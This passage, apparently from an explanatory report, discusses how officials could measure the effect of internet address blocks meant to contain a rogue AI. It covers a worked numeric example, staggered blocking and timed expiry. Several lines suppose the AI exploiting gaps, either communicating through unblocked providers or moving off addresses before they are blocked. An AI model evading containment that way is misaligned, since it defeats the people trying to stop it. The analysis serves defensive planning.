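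In an invented example, customers of provider A normally make 10,000 card payments an hour and customers of provider B make 5,000. At noon A applies the block and B waits. An attack on the banks has also begun. Over the next hour, A's payments fall to 8,200 and B's to 4,750. B's 5% drop is an estimate of the attack's effect. With the same drop and no block, A would have had about 9,500 payments, so the block prevented about 1,300.

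The subtraction is valid only if the attack affects both providers equally and the block affects only A. If the block also disables a payment company that B's customers use, B's payments fall too and the estimate is too low. The delay could also let the AI keep communicating through B for an hour. Officials could instead divide the addresses into groups and block one group at a time on every network. They could still compare the groups, but the AI would have more time to move off the addresses blocked later.

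### Automatic expiry

When a temporary block ends, investigators can measure its effects a second time. Services that recover then were probably disrupted by the block, and those that stay down probably have another problem. The European Union Intellectual Property Office's 2023 paper recommended limiting address blocks to the length of the live event. Most Spanish providers roughly did so, which helped OONI attribute the failures to the blocks. OONI also intends to put time limits on its own restrictions against suspicious devices.

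A network may not recover as soon as the cause of an outage is gone. After the November 2023 failure at the Australian provider Optus, the network's routes came back at once, but ping replies took several hours to return to normal as customers reconnected. A researcher who checked only in the first few minutes after the routes returned would wrongly attribute many of the missing replies to something else.

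Expiry conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep containment in place until authorities have verified that the threat is over. One proposed compromise is to let the block on each address expire after a day unless someone renews it, and to lift the blocks on a random 5% of addresses for 20 minutes at a time. Tests scheduled every ten minutes would then give two results for each reopened address. The AI might use the reopened addresses, but it would not know in advance which ones they would be.
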